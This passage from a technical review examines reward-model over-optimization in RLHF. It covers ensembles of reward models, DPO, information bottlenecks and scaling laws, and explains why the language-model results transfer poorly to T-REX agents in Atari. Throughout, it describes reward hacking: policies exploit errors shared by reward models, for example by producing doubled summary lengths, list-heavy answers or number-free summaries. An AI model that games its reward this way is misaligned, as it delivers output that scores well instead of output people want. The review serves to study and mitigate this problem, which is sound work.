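Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers expected. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Penalizing the KL divergence worked like stopping training early. The language model moved less far from its starting point, but the true reward at any given distance was no higher. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

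### Ensembles of reward models

Training several reward models and using the lowest score is the language-model counterpart of risk-averse training over sampled rewards. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) supported this approach in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* with experiments in a set-up like Gao's, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also ran experiments with 25% of the labels reversed.

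With best-of-n sampling, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance did not lead to over-optimization, even with n = 12,500. Using the mean reward did lead to over-optimization when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 70% to 75% with noisy ones.

Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably reducing the final true reward. With a single reward model, stopping over-optimization took a coefficient of 0.2, which did noticeably reduce the final true reward. An ensemble can therefore let a policy move further from its starting point before the learned reward becomes misleading.

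Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They used human preference data for two of their three tasks and trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by fine-tuning five separately pretrained language models five times each. Reward models that shared a pretrained model made more similar errors. In a summarization task, they used either a single reward model or an ensemble to choose the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare it with a summary from the original language model. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built on one pretrained model, and 90% with an ensemble built on five.

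But even the more varied ensembles shared some errors, and reinforcement learning exploited them. The researchers found five changes in the responses that no ensemble prevented:

- A chat assistant gave about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries became twice as long.
- The longest sequence that summaries shared with the original text also doubled.
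- A model trained for factual accuracy wrote very short summaries.
- That model also left out numbers, which made its summaries less specific.

In the preference data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning turned this weak correlation between length and preference into a large change in behaviour, much as it did with the rotation speed of the Reacher arm. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

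The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the added errors were not biased toward any particular kind of text, whereas human judges may consistently favour long or neatly formatted answers. They also limited answers to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which limits how much reward a policy can gain by writing longer answers.

Taking the minimum also requires the reward models to have a common zero point, which comparisons between two responses to the same prompt don't determine. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', the minimum is always that model's score, and the rest of the ensemble has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by penalizing reward models whose scores for a pair of responses had a sum far from zero.

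*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an ensemble's scores alone aren't enough to detect an error that all its members share. If each response's true quality is raised by some amount and every member's error on that response is lowered by the same amount, the scores and the disagreement between members don't change. In the example above, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for each step could come from three bad rewards that share an error, or they could be reasonable estimates for a designer who actually values survival at about 0.3 per step. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as a ranking of the idle game.

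Adding members doesn't help much if their errors are correlated. With J members and an average correlation ρ between their errors, averaging reduces random error as much as

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent members would. With ρ = 0.5, five reward models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them can be worth more than two. Many recent ensembles save computation by sharing most of their parameters. *UMM-RM* describes several of these designs, including one that puts several small output layers on a single network. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that such members will share many of their errors as well.

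*UMM-RM* (2025) also cites a comparison in which members with separate low-rank adapters (small trainable additions to the network's layers) resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in the output layer.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has built pessimism into other training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO also over-optimizes, along the same curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains an ensemble with DPO and derives a final policy from the lowest reward that any member implies. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026)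 replaces the reward model's single number with a probability distribution and derives one cautious reward from it for training.

Another approach limits what the reward model can represent by using an information bottleneck, which compresses each response and keeps mainly the information that helps predict preferences. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) adds a penalty during policy training and shows that, when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, training with this penalty is equivalent to training against the worst reward in a region around the best fit. The bottleneck can discard irrelevant details, but it may keep a spurious correlate such as length, because length helps predict preferences.

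The largest of these recent measurements concerns how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

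where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. This formula fitted their results closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%. It implies that K should grow only with the logarithm of M, since a larger K adds no achievable gain and risks over-optimization. Doubling the gain requires four times the logarithm, which would mean going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

The theory behind this formula leaves out the extrapolation T-REX depends on. It treats the true rewards of different responses as independent, so a comparison provides no information about any response outside the compared pair. If that were true of Breakout, ranking games with 5, 10 and 15 bricks would not help predict the reward of a game with 40. The formula's good fit suggests that this simple model describes the language-model experiments well, but it isn't evidence that extrapolation in Atari must fail.

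Evidence on larger policies is limited. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports only weak dependence on policy size, based on a study of two sizes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but that each round helps less than the last.

### What caution costs

Keeping a policy close to its data stops it from exploiting errors far from that data, but also from discovering much better behaviour there. Suppose the agent in the first bricks-and-steps example could also play a game that clears 12 bricks in 80 steps, twice as many bricks as the best demonstration. This game earns 12, 52 and −0.8 under the three sampled rewards. Its lowest return is below the best demonstration's lowest return of 0.6, so an agent that maximizes the lowest return would reject it and clear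 only 6 bricks.

An intermediate λ works better here. If the CVaR covers only the worst of the three rewards, any λ between about 0.11 and 0.72 ranks the three games correctly, with 12 bricks first, 6 bricks second and doing nothing last. With a smaller λ, the objective undervalues the long game, and with a larger one, it ranks doing nothing above the best demonstration. But these limits depend on which rewards the learner sampled, and calculating them requires already knowing the correct ranking.

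Javed and colleagues argue that a cautious agent can perform better if the demonstrations' return is subtracted from its own. The agent can then avoid risk by encountering a feature as often as the demonstrator did when the sampled rewards disagree about it, and still outperform the demonstrator by doing more of what they agree is good. This works if the features separate what is known about the reward from what is unknown. In Breakout, Bayesian REX's features did not, and the agent that scored 401 had a far lower 5th-percentile bound than the no-op policy. Risk-averse training on those sampled rewards could have discouraged the improvement that the ranking was supposed to make possible.

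### Why the language-model results don't transfer directly

A language model is already capable before RLHF begins. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had learned from a huge amount of text and from human-written answers, and the reward model was trained on comparisons between the language model's own responses. The starting policy is therefore good, and the reward model is most accurate near it, so staying close to it is a sensible precaution.

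The T-REX agents start with random behaviour, so a penalty for departing from it would discourage them from learning to play at all. The penalty could instead be for departing from the demonstrations. The theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues supports a version of this, but the learned penalty that Tien and colleagues tried made their robots perform worse.

Best-of-n sampling transfers even less well, because it can only choose among responses that the starting policy already produces. The best of 1,000 answers from a capable language model can be excellent, but the best of 1,000 Breakout games played at random would almost certainly not score 221. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a related method that reweights the starting policy's responses, so their formula provides little information about an agent that has to learn new skills.

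A reward model typically scores a complete response once, while an Atari agent collects reward at every step, so a small error can repeat tens of thousands of times in a single game. A KL divergence that is safe for a language model therefore can't serve as a safe limit for a game. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing KL divergences even between best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same language model, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for a similar gain.

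The closest Atari equivalent is the usual method of Ibarz and colleagues, in which many agents began by imitating an expert. Those agents showed no lasting hacks, but they also received new comparisons throughout training. Starting T-REX agents from an imitation of the best demonstration, while keeping the reward frozen, would show how much of the protection against hacking comes from the starting point.
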